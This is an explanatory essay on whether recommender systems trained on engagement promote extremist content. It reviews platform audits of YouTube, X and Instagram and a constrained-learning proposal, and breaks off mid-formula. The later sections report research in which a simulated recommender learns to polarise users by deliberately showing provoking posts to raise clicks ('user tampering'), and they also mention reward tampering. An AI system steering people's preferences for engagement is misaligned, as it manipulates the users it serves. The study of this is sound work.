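# Safety constraints in recommender systems: extremist content and constrained reinforcement learning

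## Recommenders, reinforcement learning and the argument for a constraint

A recommender system is software that selects a few items for a user from a very large catalogue and ranks them. Recommenders fill the home page of YouTube, the "For You" feed on X and the rows of films on Netflix. Companies usually train them to increase engagement, meaning recorded user behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes and replies. These catalogues include some extremist material, which promotes violent or hateful ideologies, although the exact definition varies between studies, platforms and laws. If the training target is watch time alone, a minute of an extremist video counts the same as a minute of a cooking lesson.

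In 2019 three researchers at OpenAI proposed handling problems of this kind, in systems that learn by trial and error, by writing the safety requirement as a constraint separate from the goal. Training then pushes the system to do its task as well as possible while keeping a separate measure of harm below a fixed limit. The researchers gave recommenders and extremist content as one example. Whether the example is sound depends partly on how recommenders work and partly on what platforms show people.

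### How a feed is produced

Companies can't run their best model over their whole catalogue each time someone opens an app, so recommender systems work in stages. *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on training these systems, describes the three usual stages. Candidate generation cuts billions of items down to a small set that might interest the user. Ranking uses a more elaborate model to score each candidate, typically on the predicted chance of a click or time spent. Re-ranking then adjusts the order for other aims, such as variety or revenue.

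A common design for the first stage represents each user and item as a list of numbers and retrieves the items whose numbers best match the user's. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, give two reasons for keeping this step separate from ranking. Rankers are slow and need a lot of computing power. They are also trained on items that an earlier stage had already selected as relevant, so they score the rest of the catalogue poorly.

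The code that X (2026) released for its "For You" feed uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, to rank posts from accounts the user follows and from elsewhere on the platform. According to ByteByteGo's *The Algorithm That Powers Your X (Twitter) Post*, the model outputs a separate probability for each kind of engagement. A designer then has to decide how much each kind is worth. Suppose a like is worth one point and a reply ten. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. A more quarrelsome post, with chances of 5% and 3%, scores 0.05 + 0.3 = 0.35 and ranks higher. If a reply is also worth one point, the first post ranks higher, with 0.11 against 0.08.

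The staged design is about a decade old and is now changing. *TGR* (2026), a paper from the Chinese company Tencent, describes an industry-wide move toward single generative models, which write out a list of recommendations much as a chatbot writes a sentence. Tencent's own models serve hundreds of millions of users, and the company installs each one behind its existing safety filters. Its rules about harmful content therefore sit outside the trained model, whereas the constraint that OpenAI's researchers had in mind would be part of the training.

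### Why platforms train on engagement

Companies have more data on engagement than explicit feedback from users, because clicks and viewing times are logged automatically. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), who built a recommender for YouTube, note in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* that most users have seen only a small fraction of the catalogue and have given explicit feedback on even less of it.

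Each signal is misleading in its own way, and YouTube has described adding several over time. In 2008 its system ranked videos by popularity. By 2011 the company had noticed that people clicked on promising titles and then did not watch the videos, so it added watch time as a signal in 2012. Views immediately fell by 20%. But watch time includes late-night hours that people regret, so YouTube also asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Most viewers never answer, so a model predicts the ratings they would have given.

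Better measures of satisfaction don't fully solve the problem because, as YouTube concedes, a viewer may be very satisfied by videos claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube handles such videos separately. It trains a classifier to reproduce human evaluators' ratings, then demotes videos the classifier marks as borderline, meaning that they come close to breaking its rules without doing so.

### Recommendation as trial and error

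Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software acts, the result receives a numerical score, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely.

In an app that shows one video after another, the *state* is the app's current record of the viewer, which includes the videos watched, skipped or liked, and perhaps the device and the time of day. The *action* is the next video. The *reward* is a number computed from what the viewer does with that video, such as the minutes watched. After each video, the app adds an entry to the record, which gives a new state, and picks again. The *policy* is the rule for picking. Given a state $s$, it assigns each video $a$ a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of being picked next.

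The difference from ordinary ranking is that the target covers the whole session. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose one video would hold a viewer for 5 minutes, after which the viewer closes the app. Another would hold the same viewer for only 3 minutes but lead on to two more videos of 4 minutes each. A system that looks one step ahead picks the first. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the second is worth 3 + 3.6 + 3.24 = 9.84, and reinforcement learning favours it.

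In practice, rewards usually combine more than one signal. For a music feed, Matveev and colleagues give one point for a like plus 0.1 times the fraction of the track the user heard, so a like counts as much as ten complete listens.

Chen and colleagues applied this scheme to YouTube, with millions of videos as possible actions. They used REINFORCE, an algorithm that raises the probability of an action more when more reward followed it. The rewards came from logs of videos that earlier recommenders had chosen, so they corrected for this by weighting each logged choice. If the old policy showed a video 1% of the time in some state and the new one would show it 2% of the time, the logged outcome counts double.

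Reweighting cannot help with a video that no earlier policy picked. To learn how viewers respond to it, the app has to show it to some of them. Trying actions with unknown results is called *exploration*, and Chen and colleagues write that in recommendation, "observing reward requires giving a real recommendation to a real user". A chess program that explores a bad move loses a game against itself, but a recommender that explores an extremist video shows it to a person, and any harm is done by the time the system records the response.

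A simulated audience would avoid this. In 2018, Chen and colleagues thought realistic simulation of users was unworkable. *RecoMind* (2025) described a simulator of user feedback that allows offline exploration, and Matveev and colleagues built a similar model from logs. They also warn that a model fitted to one policy's data can be badly biased when used to evaluate another policy. The logs presumably contain little data on material that a platform rarely shows.

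Fewer recommenders use reinforcement learning than the research literature might suggest. Matveev and colleagues write that companies typically optimise for immediate feedback, and they attribute the slow uptake of reinforcement learning to sparse data, uncertain reward design, infrastructure and the difficulty of testing a policy offline. In their view, even some recent systems that do use it, such as OneRec from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, align the recommender with a ranking model's scores rather than optimise long-term reward. Concerns about training on engagement therefore apply to many more systems than concerns about reinforcement learning.

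### Where the example comes from

*Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) starts from exploration. Most successes of reinforcement learning had come in simulators, where a harmful trial hurts nobody. The researchers expected training to move into the real world because human behaviour is hard to simulate, and they listed four areas where trial and error could then do damage. Robots and self-driving cars might injure people, systems that manage power grids might wreck infrastructure, and question-answering systems might give false answers about medical emergencies. The fourth area was recommender systems, which "should not expose users to psychologically harmful or extremist content".

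Ray and colleagues used this list to argue that constraints suit such requirements better than penalties mixed into the reward. Their benchmark has simulated robots steering around obstacles and does not include a recommender. Their only source for the recommender example is a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as possible with their money or careers.

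In their May 2019 post *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, Vendrov and Nixon write that the big platforms optimise for numbers that are easy to measure but only weakly related to what users care about. They say this results in addictive software with side effects that include "political radicalization". They also list "traumatizing or extremely psychologically manipulative content" among the things a better recommender would help people avoid, but they do not discuss extremist content as such.

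In most of the post, Vendrov and Nixon argue for improving recommenders on grounds that don't depend on whether they radicalise people. They estimate that people spend 2.4 billion hours a day on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or 100 million person-years every year. If better recommenders made that time 1% better, the gain would be about a million years of healthy life annually. Vendrov and Nixon also expect the techniques to help control more advanced AI, which is their main argument.

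In a comment on the post, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah reviewed its evidence. The passage on side effects linked to four sources. Two were news articles, which Shah disregards on principle. Another was a study of what users believe about Facebook's algorithm, and the last was a paper on phones and mental capacity, where the effect might have nothing to do with recommenders. Shah was convinced neither that there was a major problem nor that there was none. Another commenter noted that the source on radicalization was a *New York Times* article, and that a new paper disputed the newspaper's claims.

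One of the post's authors agreed with Shah. A note added to the post in October 2021 calls the evidence for concrete harms "quite weak and speculative" and adds that the main argument does not strongly depend on it. OpenAI's example does depend on that evidence, at least judging by its citation, and Ray and colleagues had published two years before the note was added.

Shah's doubt also rests on limited evidence. In a longer note, Shah found the widely read arguments against recommenders poor. A reader objected that companies have an obvious incentive to train systems that keep people on their platforms as long as possible. Shah thought this was reason to consider the hypothesis but not to think it likely, and the data Shah had seen did not favour it. But Shah had not systematically reviewed that data, and admitted to having only anecdotes and armchair speculation to counter the arguments.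 The exchange shows that the post had not adequately supported its claim, but it leaves open what a proper study of the platforms would find.

### The argument in four premises

The sentence from OpenAI states a requirement, and a requirement can be reasonable even if systems seldom break it. Nobody needs proof that robots often injure people before forbidding them to. Rebuilding the way a platform trains its recommender is a larger step, and the argument for it needs four premises:

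1. Recommenders sometimes promote extremist content.
2. Training on engagement can cause this.
3. A separate constraint expresses the requirement better than a modified reward does.
4. Designers can specify the constraint and measure whether a system meets it.

A recommender can promote extremist videos for different reasons. It might show them mainly to people who already look for them, responding to a taste it did not create. Or it might learn that some viewers stay longer when it leads them to such videos gradually. One of the post's authors thought that recommenders trained with reinforcement learning were capable of such novel sequences of actions. Shah thought that most of them repeat what has worked before.

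YouTube disputes that engagement favours such material at all. It says it has found no evidence that borderline videos are more engaging on average, and that total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months when it demoted tabloid-style content. The company has an interest in this conclusion. The averages also matter less than they seem to, because a recommender chooses videos for each viewer individually. YouTube itself says that borderline content satisfies a very small portion of viewers, and a system trained on engagement would keep showing it to them.

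The argument for a separate constraint is partly about engineering. Ray and colleagues point out that a designer who uses a penalty must guess in advance how large it has to be. YouTube already demotes borderline videos separately from its engagement signals, but demotion does not cap how often people see such videos overall. The company does state a goal in the form of a constraint, which is to keep views of borderline content that come from recommendations below 0.5% of all views.

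Specifying the cost may be the hardest part. Ray and colleagues acknowledge the objection that a constraint moves the problem of stating what people want without solving it, because someone still has to define the cost. In a comment on the forum post, an engineer on Netflix's recommender wrote that they did not know how to measure whether a recommender served its users' interests. Vendrov and Nixon themselves warned that a system built to reduce anger might suppress justified anger, for example at a genocide. A classifier for extremist content could similarly flag a news report on an attack because it contains the attacker's own footage.

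## What studies of real platforms have found

Most research on recommenders and extremist content concerns YouTube, and much of it tests whether people who start with an ordinary video and follow one recommendation after another end up watching extremists they never went looking for. Critics call this a "rabbit hole". In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the *New York Times* that YouTube might be one of the century's most powerful instruments of radicalisation, and journalists described people whose lives such videos had upended.

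The story combines a claim about exposure with a claim about belief. Exposure means that the platform shows an item to a user, whether or not the user watches it, and researchers can record it directly. Finding out whether exposure changed anyone's mind requires experiments on people, and few have been done.

### Following the recommendations

The cheapest way to test YouTube's recommender is to use a program instead of viewers. The program starts from a chosen video, collects the videos YouTube recommends beside it, repeats this for each of those, and maps the routes. Yesilada and Lewandowsky (2022), in *Systematic review*, assessed 23 studies of YouTube, many of which used roughly this method. They judged that 14 implicated the recommender in leading viewers to problematic content, two did not, and seven had mixed results. Seven of the 23 studies were about extremist content, and six of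 those implicated the recommender.

The count is weaker evidence against YouTube than it looks. It includes studies that found the recommender led from harmless videos to harmful ones, but also studies that found it offered more harmful videos to someone already watching one. Only four of the 23 studies allowed for personalisation, so most mapped routes that viewers could take without measuring how many viewers take them. Papadamou and colleagues, for example, estimated that a viewer who starts from a harmless video and clicks at random has an 18.8% chance of meeting a video from the misogynist "incel" subculture within five recommendations.

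Whittaker, Looney and colleagues (2021), in *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content*, studied YouTube using audit accounts, which researchers or their software operate to see what a platform recommends. In January and February 2019 they ran three accounts, each subscribed to the same ten far-right and ten apolitical channels. For the first week, the accounts only loaded the homepage. Then one played seven far-right videos for every three apolitical ones, another did the reverse, and the third stayed idle. Two coders sorted the recommended videos, labelling a video "extreme" only if it justified or glorified violence, or portrayed a group as less than human. They labelled radical videos that did neither "fringe".

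YouTube became twice as likely to show extreme videos to the account that favoured far-right channels. It also placed these videos higher on the page, at a median position of 5 out of 18, compared with 10 for moderate videos. The account that favoured apolitical channels was about three times less likely to see extreme videos, although both accounts had the same subscriptions.

Whittaker and colleagues repeated the experiment on Reddit and found no significant effect. They also compared timelines on Gab, a smaller network that hosts far-right material, and found no promotion of extreme posts. Both results are weak. Only 30 of the 2,100 Reddit posts were extreme, too few to rule out a modest effect, and technical faults at Gab limited the researchers to five sessions.

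The YouTube result is clearer but narrow, because all three accounts had subscribed to ten far-right channels before the test began. The test could therefore show how the recommender responds to an existing interest in far-right content, but not whether it creates one.

### Who watches extremist channels

Audit accounts cannot show how many real people behave like those accounts. To find out, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, recruited 1,181 Americans through the polling company YouGov. (A different Chen and colleagues built a recommender for YouTube.) Participants installed a browser extension that logged the pages they visited between July and December 2020 and saved a copy of each YouTube video page, including its recommendations. The researchers recruited extra people who used YouTube heavily or had expressed strong racial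 or gender resentment in earlier surveys, then weighted the results to resemble the US adult population.

They classified videos by channel, using lists from academics, journalists and monitoring groups. The 290 "extremist" channels included white supremacist David Duke's. The 322 "alternative" channels ranged from Joe Rogan's podcast to channels run by men's rights activists.

Only 6% of participants watched any extremist channel in those five months, and 15% watched an alternative one. Extremist channels received 0.5% of all video views. The 0.6% of participants who watched extremist channels most, equivalent to about seven people in a sample of this size, accounted for 80% of the time spent on them. These viewers spent a median of 16 hours a week on YouTube, compared with about 12 minutes for all participants.

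Much of this viewing looks deliberate. People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85% of the views. Nearly half of views of extremist channels came directly after a visit to a page outside YouTube, such as a search engine or another social network, although the share for ordinary channels was only a little lower. Attitudes from a 2018 survey also predicted who would watch. According to the researchers' model, someone at the bottom of a scale of hostile sexism would spend 0.08 minutes a week on extremist channels, while someone at the top would spend 51 minutes.

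On YouTube, 41% of the recommendations shown beside an extremist video led to another extremist channel. Such recommendations were very rare beside news and ordinary videos, which made up about 97% of viewing.

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues defined the rabbit hole precisely, which earlier accounts had not done. They started with every case in which someone followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel, then added conditions one at a time.

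| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The new channel was of a more extreme type than the last | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The participant did not subscribe to the new channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The participant subscribed to no channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

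If only moves that ended at an extremist channel count, the last row falls to 0.002% of visits and 1.0% of participants.

The definition is strict and leaves out recommendations that people saw but ignored. Participants who subscribed to no extremist channels saw 55% of all recommendations for such channels. These participants were the great majority of the sample, so each saw few, but a limit on what a recommender shows people would have to count every one of those recommendations.

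Chen, Nyhan and colleagues describe their figures as a lower bound. Their browser extension did not cover phones, and heavy consumers of fringe material are hard to recruit. The study also began after YouTube changed its recommender in 2019. If the older system introduced people to extremist channels, those people might well have subscribed by 2020, and the researchers would then have counted them as having sought the videos out.

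### Bots that copy a real viewer

The participants in that study had YouTube's recommendations in front of them throughout, so their records do not show how much of the viewing was due to the recommender and how much to their own tastes. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, designed an experiment to separate the two:

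1. The researchers take 120 consecutive videos that a real person watched. The histories come from a panel of about 88,000 Americans whose desktop browsing the company Nielsen recorded in 2021 and 2022.
2. Four bots, each logged into a Google account with an empty viewing history, watch the first 60 of those videos in order. YouTube now has the same information about all four.
3. One bot, the control, goes on to watch the person's remaining 60 videos. The others watch 60 videos that YouTube recommends. One always takes the top video in the sidebar, one picks from the sidebar at random, and one picks from the homepage at random.
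4. The researchers give every video a partisanship score based on its channel, then compare the control with each of the other bots.

The scores centre on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.08, and anything above 0.16 counts as far right. Suppose the control averages 0.20 and the bot that follows the top recommendation averages 0.12. The difference is

$$y_{\text{control}} - y_{\text{bot}} = 0.20 - 0.12 = 0.08,$$

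and the researchers attribute it to the person's own preferences. If the recommender were pulling right-wing viewers further out than they would go by themselves, the difference would be negative.

The researchers used 125 viewing histories, 93 of them from the roughly 1% in which far-right material dominated the person's news viewing. The gap was positive, meaning that YouTube offered these viewers milder videos than they went on to watch. The researchers estimated it at 0.047 for the homepage, 0.029 for the top sidebar video and 0.016 for random sidebar videos. It widened with the number of far-right videos in the history and did not change as the bots watched more. A smaller experiment with far-left histories gave similar results.

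A second experiment tested how quickly YouTube adjusts when a viewer's taste changes. Bots copied a far-right viewer for 30 videos and then switched to copying a centrist. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 more videos, but a few were still appearing on the homepage after 90.

This experiment provides the strongest evidence against the rabbit hole on YouTube, but its control watches the videos of a person who also had a recommender. The person presumably reached some of those 60 videos by following YouTube's suggestions. The experiment therefore compares following recommendations blindly with using them selectively, and cannot show what people would watch if YouTube made no recommendations. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also measured partisanship, which is not the same as extremism, and their bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

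Their result is compatible with that of Whittaker and colleagues, because a recommender can respond to a far-right viewer with more far-right videos and still offer fewer than the viewer would choose. That would largely rule out the recommender as the cause of the viewer's taste, but it would still violate a rule against showing people extremist content, which applies even to people who want it.

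### What the feed on X changes

If recommendations also affect which accounts people follow, a subscription is poor evidence of what someone originally wanted. Some of the best evidence on whether recommendations have this effect comes from the platform X.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, ran a randomised experiment on 4,965 American X users in summer 2023. They paid each participant to use one of two feeds for about seven weeks. The chronological feed listed posts from accounts the user followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed reordered those posts and added others. Before the experiment, 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed.

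Among those users, switching to the algorithmic feed moved opinions on policy and current events to the right by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. For example, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching had no significant effect on which party people identified with or on hostility between the parties. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no detectable effect on political views.

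Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm promoted conservative posts, and users who saw them began following conservative activists. Users who then turn the algorithm off still follow those accounts and see their posts. This could also be why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, in which researchers switched the algorithm off during the 2020 US election, detected no change in political attitudes.

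The experiment shows that a recommender can change whom people follow and that the change can outlast the recommendations, though it concerned ordinary conservative opinions and did not test extremist content. If YouTube's recommender had the same effect before 2019, some of the subscribers whom Chen, Nyhan and colleagues observed in 2020 may have subscribed because of earlier recommendations.

In a second study of X, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined the link between engagement and what people want. They surveyed 715 American users about 19 values, such as tradition and caring for others, and used a language model to judge which values the posts in each person's feeds expressed. According to Infobae's *Por qué el algoritmo del feed muestra publicaciones que chocan* (2026), the accounts people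 followed tended to match their values, with a correlation of 0.302. For the posts the algorithm amplified, the correlation was −0.150.

Replies may explain the difference. Users liked and reposted what they agreed with, but often replied to posts they objected to. Replies were only 6.8% of interactions, but according to X's documentation, a reply can have up to 27 times the weight of a like. At that maximum, replies would make up about two-thirds of the total weight if every other interaction counted as a single like.

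The study's data do not fully establish that ranking by engagement steers feeds towards outrage, although Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) presents the study as evidence of this. As NDTV points out, the researchers observed the feeds without altering the algorithm, so they cannot be sure that replies cause the mismatch. The algorithm mainly amplified posts about following rules, social security and tradition, and a post can clash with someone's values without being extreme. The study gives some support to the premise that training on engagement promotes things people do not want, but little evidence of how often those things are extremist.

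### Instagram in 2026

In November 2026 the Nexus Project, which researches antisemitism, published a test of Instagram in which a researcher opened a new account and searched for "synagogue". Within an hour Instagram had recommended 15 videos, of which 14 were antisemitic and nine came from verified accounts, according to The Christian Century's *Instagram is rife with antisemitic content, report says*.

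*Instagram's Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a passage from the report that makes this less surprising. The researcher had spent almost an hour watching antisemitic Reels (Instagram's short videos) before the feed filled up. Like the YouTube accounts of 2019, this one mostly shows how a recommender responds to what a viewer chooses to watch, although Instagram's responded very quickly. The search results are harder to explain this way. On one new account, the first result for "synagogue" was a video with over a million views in which an AI-generated rabbi welcomed the Antichrist.

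Harrison Dupré, a writer for the news site Futurism, repeated the test in *I Created a Completely Fresh Instagram Account* (2026). Harrison Dupré searched for neutral terms such as "rabbi" and "Judaism" and liked, shared and followed nothing. Antisemitic conspiracy theories reached the home feed within 20 minutes and filled it within an hour. Other kinds of extremism followed, including racial pseudoscience and praise for Hitler. The article at first attributes this to the searches alone, but Harrison Dupré had also opened some of the hateful posts and scrolled through accounts that shared them.

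Meta, which owns Instagram, replied that creating an account specifically to engage with certain content does not represent genuine use. This is a fair reason not to treat the feed as typical. But a pupil researching a school project might make the same searches and open a strange post out of curiosity, which would give Instagram the same signals. Meta's reply also does not address the first searches, which returned hateful memes among the top results before the account had any history.

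The Combat Antisemitism Movement, a campaign group, had tried to avoid the problem in a test earlier that year. JNS's *Instagram algorithm steers users toward antisemitic content within days, watchdog says* describes two accounts that engaged only with non-political self-improvement posts, for 45 minutes a day over three days. On the account that followed wellness topics, the group could classify 59 videos and judged more than 32% of them antisemitic. On the account that followed fitness, it judged 24% of 71 antisemitic.

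If these numbers are typical, Instagram shows hateful material to people who have given no sign of wanting it. However, two accounts are a very small sample, and the group counted "coded" as well as explicit antisemitism, which is partly a matter of judgement. The group's claim that the share grew over time is also odd, because 24% of 71 videos is 17, and JNS reports that the fitness account received 17 in a single session, which would mean that they all came at once.

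Jewish Insider's *New report highlights fake AI rabbis spreading antisemitism on Instagram* (2026) says that in March the same group documented 100 antisemitic posts that Instagram had recommended over 96 hours. This count is hard to interpret without the number of other posts in the same feeds.

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which monitors antisemitism, reported 253 items of hateful and extremist content to Instagram to test whether it would remove them. Instagram took down 11 accounts and 8 posts, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Moderation cuts allow for most extremist, antisemitic content on Instagram*. Instagram can still recommend material it leaves up, but the test did not measure how often it does.

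### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from timing. Whittaker and colleagues collected their data as YouTube was announcing changes to its recommender, while the studies that found few rabbit holes came later. YouTube says the changes halved the time people spent watching borderline content and harmful misinformation that it had recommended. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues noted that nobody had checked the company's figures against independent records of what people watched. Hosseinmardi and colleagues add that nobody can now rebuild the old YouTube to test it. Rabbit holes may have been common before 2019, but the later studies cannot show whether they were.

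They also cannot clear Instagram. It is a different platform with a different recommender, and its owner scaled back moderation in January 2025.

Researchers have also drawn opposite conclusions from similar evidence because they asked different questions. Yesilada and Lewandowsky's review lists an early report by Chen and colleagues, based on the same browser-extension method, among the 14 studies that implicate YouTube. They included it because YouTube recommended more extremist videos to people who watched them. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues found the same pattern in the later paper, but they asked whether YouTube leads new people to such videos and concluded that it rarely does. Both readings are correct, since YouTube did recommend extremist channels, but mostly where someone was already watching them.

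The evidence supports the first premise of the argument for a constraint, which is only that recommenders sometimes promote extremist content. There is little evidence for the stronger claim that YouTube's recommender has routinely led ordinary viewers to such content since 2019. For Instagram, the evidence for that claim comes from a handful of accounts run by campaigners and journalists.

Rare events can still involve many people. Hosseinmardi and colleagues put YouTube's active users in the United States at more than 250 million. If 1% of them followed a recommendation to an unfamiliar extremist channel, as 1% of participants did in 2020, that would be 2.5 million people in about five months. The estimate is rough because 1% of the sample was only about a dozen participants.

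Average exposure is also a poor guide to what the most exposed people see. Meta told the Nexus Project that the prevalence of hateful conduct on its platforms had stayed consistent since 2025. Prevalence is the share of all exposures that are of a given kind. Meta's statement could be true even if the feeds that the Nexus Project and Futurism described are real. Suppose a platform has a million users who each see 100 posts a day, and 1,000 of them see 90 hateful posts each. If nobody else sees any, prevalence is 90,000 out of 100 million, or 0.09%. Another 100 such users would raise it only to 0.099%.

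## How a recommender trained on engagement can learn to steer its users

Studies of YouTube, X and Instagram record what recommenders show people, but provide less evidence about why they show it. The second premise of the argument for a constraint is that training on engagement can lead a system to promote extremist content. In the simplest case, some people engage with such content and the system gives them more of it. In 2019 the computer scientist Stuart Russell raised a more troubling possibility, that a system might learn to choose items for their long-term influence on users as well as for how well they match users' current interests.

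### The user as part of the problem

Researchers formalise this with a *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor $\gamma$ and a *transition function*. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. For a recommender, it describes how the user responds to a recommendation, including whether they click, whether they close the app, and what they will want to watch tomorrow. The function isn't known in advance, so the system has to learn about it from recorded behaviour.

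The action can be a single item or a whole list. Lists make the problem much larger, because there are about 655 million ways to pick five videos from 60 and put them in order. According to *SWIM* (2026), the main feed of the video app Kuaishou generates about 70 lists from 60 candidates and uses another model to pick one.

An app's record of a user is also incomplete. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, describe two students, Alice and Bob, who each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a hidden variable, $\theta$, for the interests that the record misses. These interests affect what the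 user does next, and what the user sees can change them.

Whether training rewards a change in $\theta$ depends on how far ahead it looks. A system that maximises the next click picks the action $a$ with the highest expected reward given the user's present interests:

$$\max_a \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(a, \theta_t)\right].$$

The action may also change the user, but that happens after the click and training gives no credit for it. A system that maximises engagement over weeks solves a different problem:

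$$\max_a \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(a, \theta_t) + \gamma V(\theta_{t+1})\right],$$

where $V$ is the discounted engagement it can expect from then on. Because $\theta_{t+1}$ depends partly on $a$, an item that earns nothing today can still score well if it leaves the user easier to engage tomorrow.

Suppose a user clicks on 40% of posts from a familiar source and 10% of posts from a source that annoys them. Seeing one annoying post makes them more loyal to the familiar source, and from then on they click on 50% of its posts. Showing the annoying post loses 0.3 clicks now and gains 0.1 clicks at every later step. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, the later gains add up to $0.1\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which exceeds the loss if $\gamma$ is above 0.75. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2024) mentions two earlier research systems with discount factors of 0.4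 and 0.9. The later gains would be about 0.07 clicks at 0.4 and 0.9 clicks at 0.9, so only the system with the higher discount factor would learn to show the annoying post.

It is unclear whether steering users toward extremist content would increase watch time in this way. In the browser-extension study of 2020, the people who watched extremist channels most also spent many times longer on YouTube than the typical participant. A system that could turn an ordinary viewer into one of them would gain far more watch time. But the figures do not show that any series of recommendations can do this, and these people may have been heavy viewers before they found the channels.

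### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term *user tampering* for a recommender that influences people's opinions as part of a policy for maximising engagement. They base their argument on a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. Designers intend one path, in which a recommendation affects the user's recorded behaviour, which determines the reward. But a longer path runs from the recommendation to the user's interests, then to later behaviour and later reward.

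The longer path only makes tampering possible. Training will favour tampering if recommendations can shift people's interests in a direction that raises engagement. Kasirzadeh and Evans call tampering *learnable* when this condition holds. A policy *exploits* tampering if, in at least one state, its recommendation differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later interests.

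This definition avoids guessing what software intends, but it is broad. It would also cover a music app that starts people on easy jazz because they will come to enjoy harder jazz. A company also cannot apply the test directly to a live platform, because it cannot train a system in the other world.

They also considered fixes from research on *reward tampering*, in which a system interferes with the function that computes its own reward. Most do not apply here, because a recommender changes the user and leaves the reward function alone. One fix that could work in principle is to reward the recommender for the engagement predicted by a model of the user's original interests, rather than for the user's actual engagement. But someone who became interested in politics through friends would then keep getting a feed based on their old interests.

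To find out whether an algorithm would learn to tamper with its users, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a feed that makes 30 recommendations, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each click earns one point, and $\gamma$ is 0.999, so later clicks count almost in full. A "strong left" user initially clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. The researchers also programmed partisan users to become more likely, on average, to click on their own side's posts each time they see one from the opposing side, up to a ceiling of 75%.

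Under this rule, a recommender can get more clicks by provoking a user. A strong left user whose habits stayed the same would click on 12 of 30 left-wing posts. If ten right-wing posts were enough to bring the user to the ceiling, the user would click on one of those ten and 15 of the remaining 20 left-wing posts, for a total of 16 clicks.

The researchers trained the recommender with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. The recommender's only inputs were how many posts it had shown from each source and how many the user had clicked. It learned a strategy with three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it tested which side the user was on. In the second quarter it showed mostly posts from the opposing side, and in the second half mostly posts from the user's own side. It used the same strategy on four kinds of partisan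 user it had not been trained on. Centrists, whom the rule did not affect, got mostly centrist posts.

Kasirzadeh and Evans compared this with a crude alternative that recommends at random for the first third of the session, then recommends only the source with the most clicks per post. The alternative earned similar rewards. They conclude that a good policy without deliberate polarisation was available, but training runs kept producing the one that polarised users.

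A feed that picks ten posts at random from three sources will include about three from the opposing side, and each polarises the user a little. Some of the alternative's reward in this comparison may therefore come from the same effect, and the researchers did not test a policy that avoids it completely. The similar rewards suggest that tampering gained little over a simple policy. Q-learning can find a small advantage in a simulation with unlimited practice, but on a real platform noise might hide it.

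The larger limitation is that the researchers wrote the polarising effect into the simulation. They based it loosely on experiments in which exposure to opposing views made people more partisan, but they acknowledge that their version is greatly simplified. The simulation shows that a standard algorithm can find and use such an effect if one exists, but not how strong the effect is in real people or whether a system with millions of items and noisy data would find it. The simulation also contains no extremist content.

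### Estimating preference shifts before launch

Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues asked in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) how a company could detect this problem before it launches a recommender. A *preference shift* is a change that recommendations cause in what a user wants. It is hard to measure because nobody can observe preferences directly.

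Their method starts with logs of the lists that users saw and the items they chose. A neural network estimates a user's current preferences from the user's history. The researchers assume a formula that links preferences to choices, so they can train the network by checking whether its estimates predict the next choice. To test a new policy, they generate a list with it, predict the user's choice with the network, add that choice to the history, and repeat. This forecasts how preferences would develop under a policy that no real user has encountered.

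Forecasting a shift in users' preferences does not establish whether it is bad. Carroll and colleagues name a few shifts they consider safe and treat large departures from these as suspect, without trying to define bad shifts. They call the area around the safe shifts a *trust region*. One safe option is no change from the user's initial preferences. Another is the change that would occur if the user got random recommendations, which they treat as a rough stand-in for natural development.

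The distance from a safe shift is

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t \cdot u_t^{\pi} - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\right],$$

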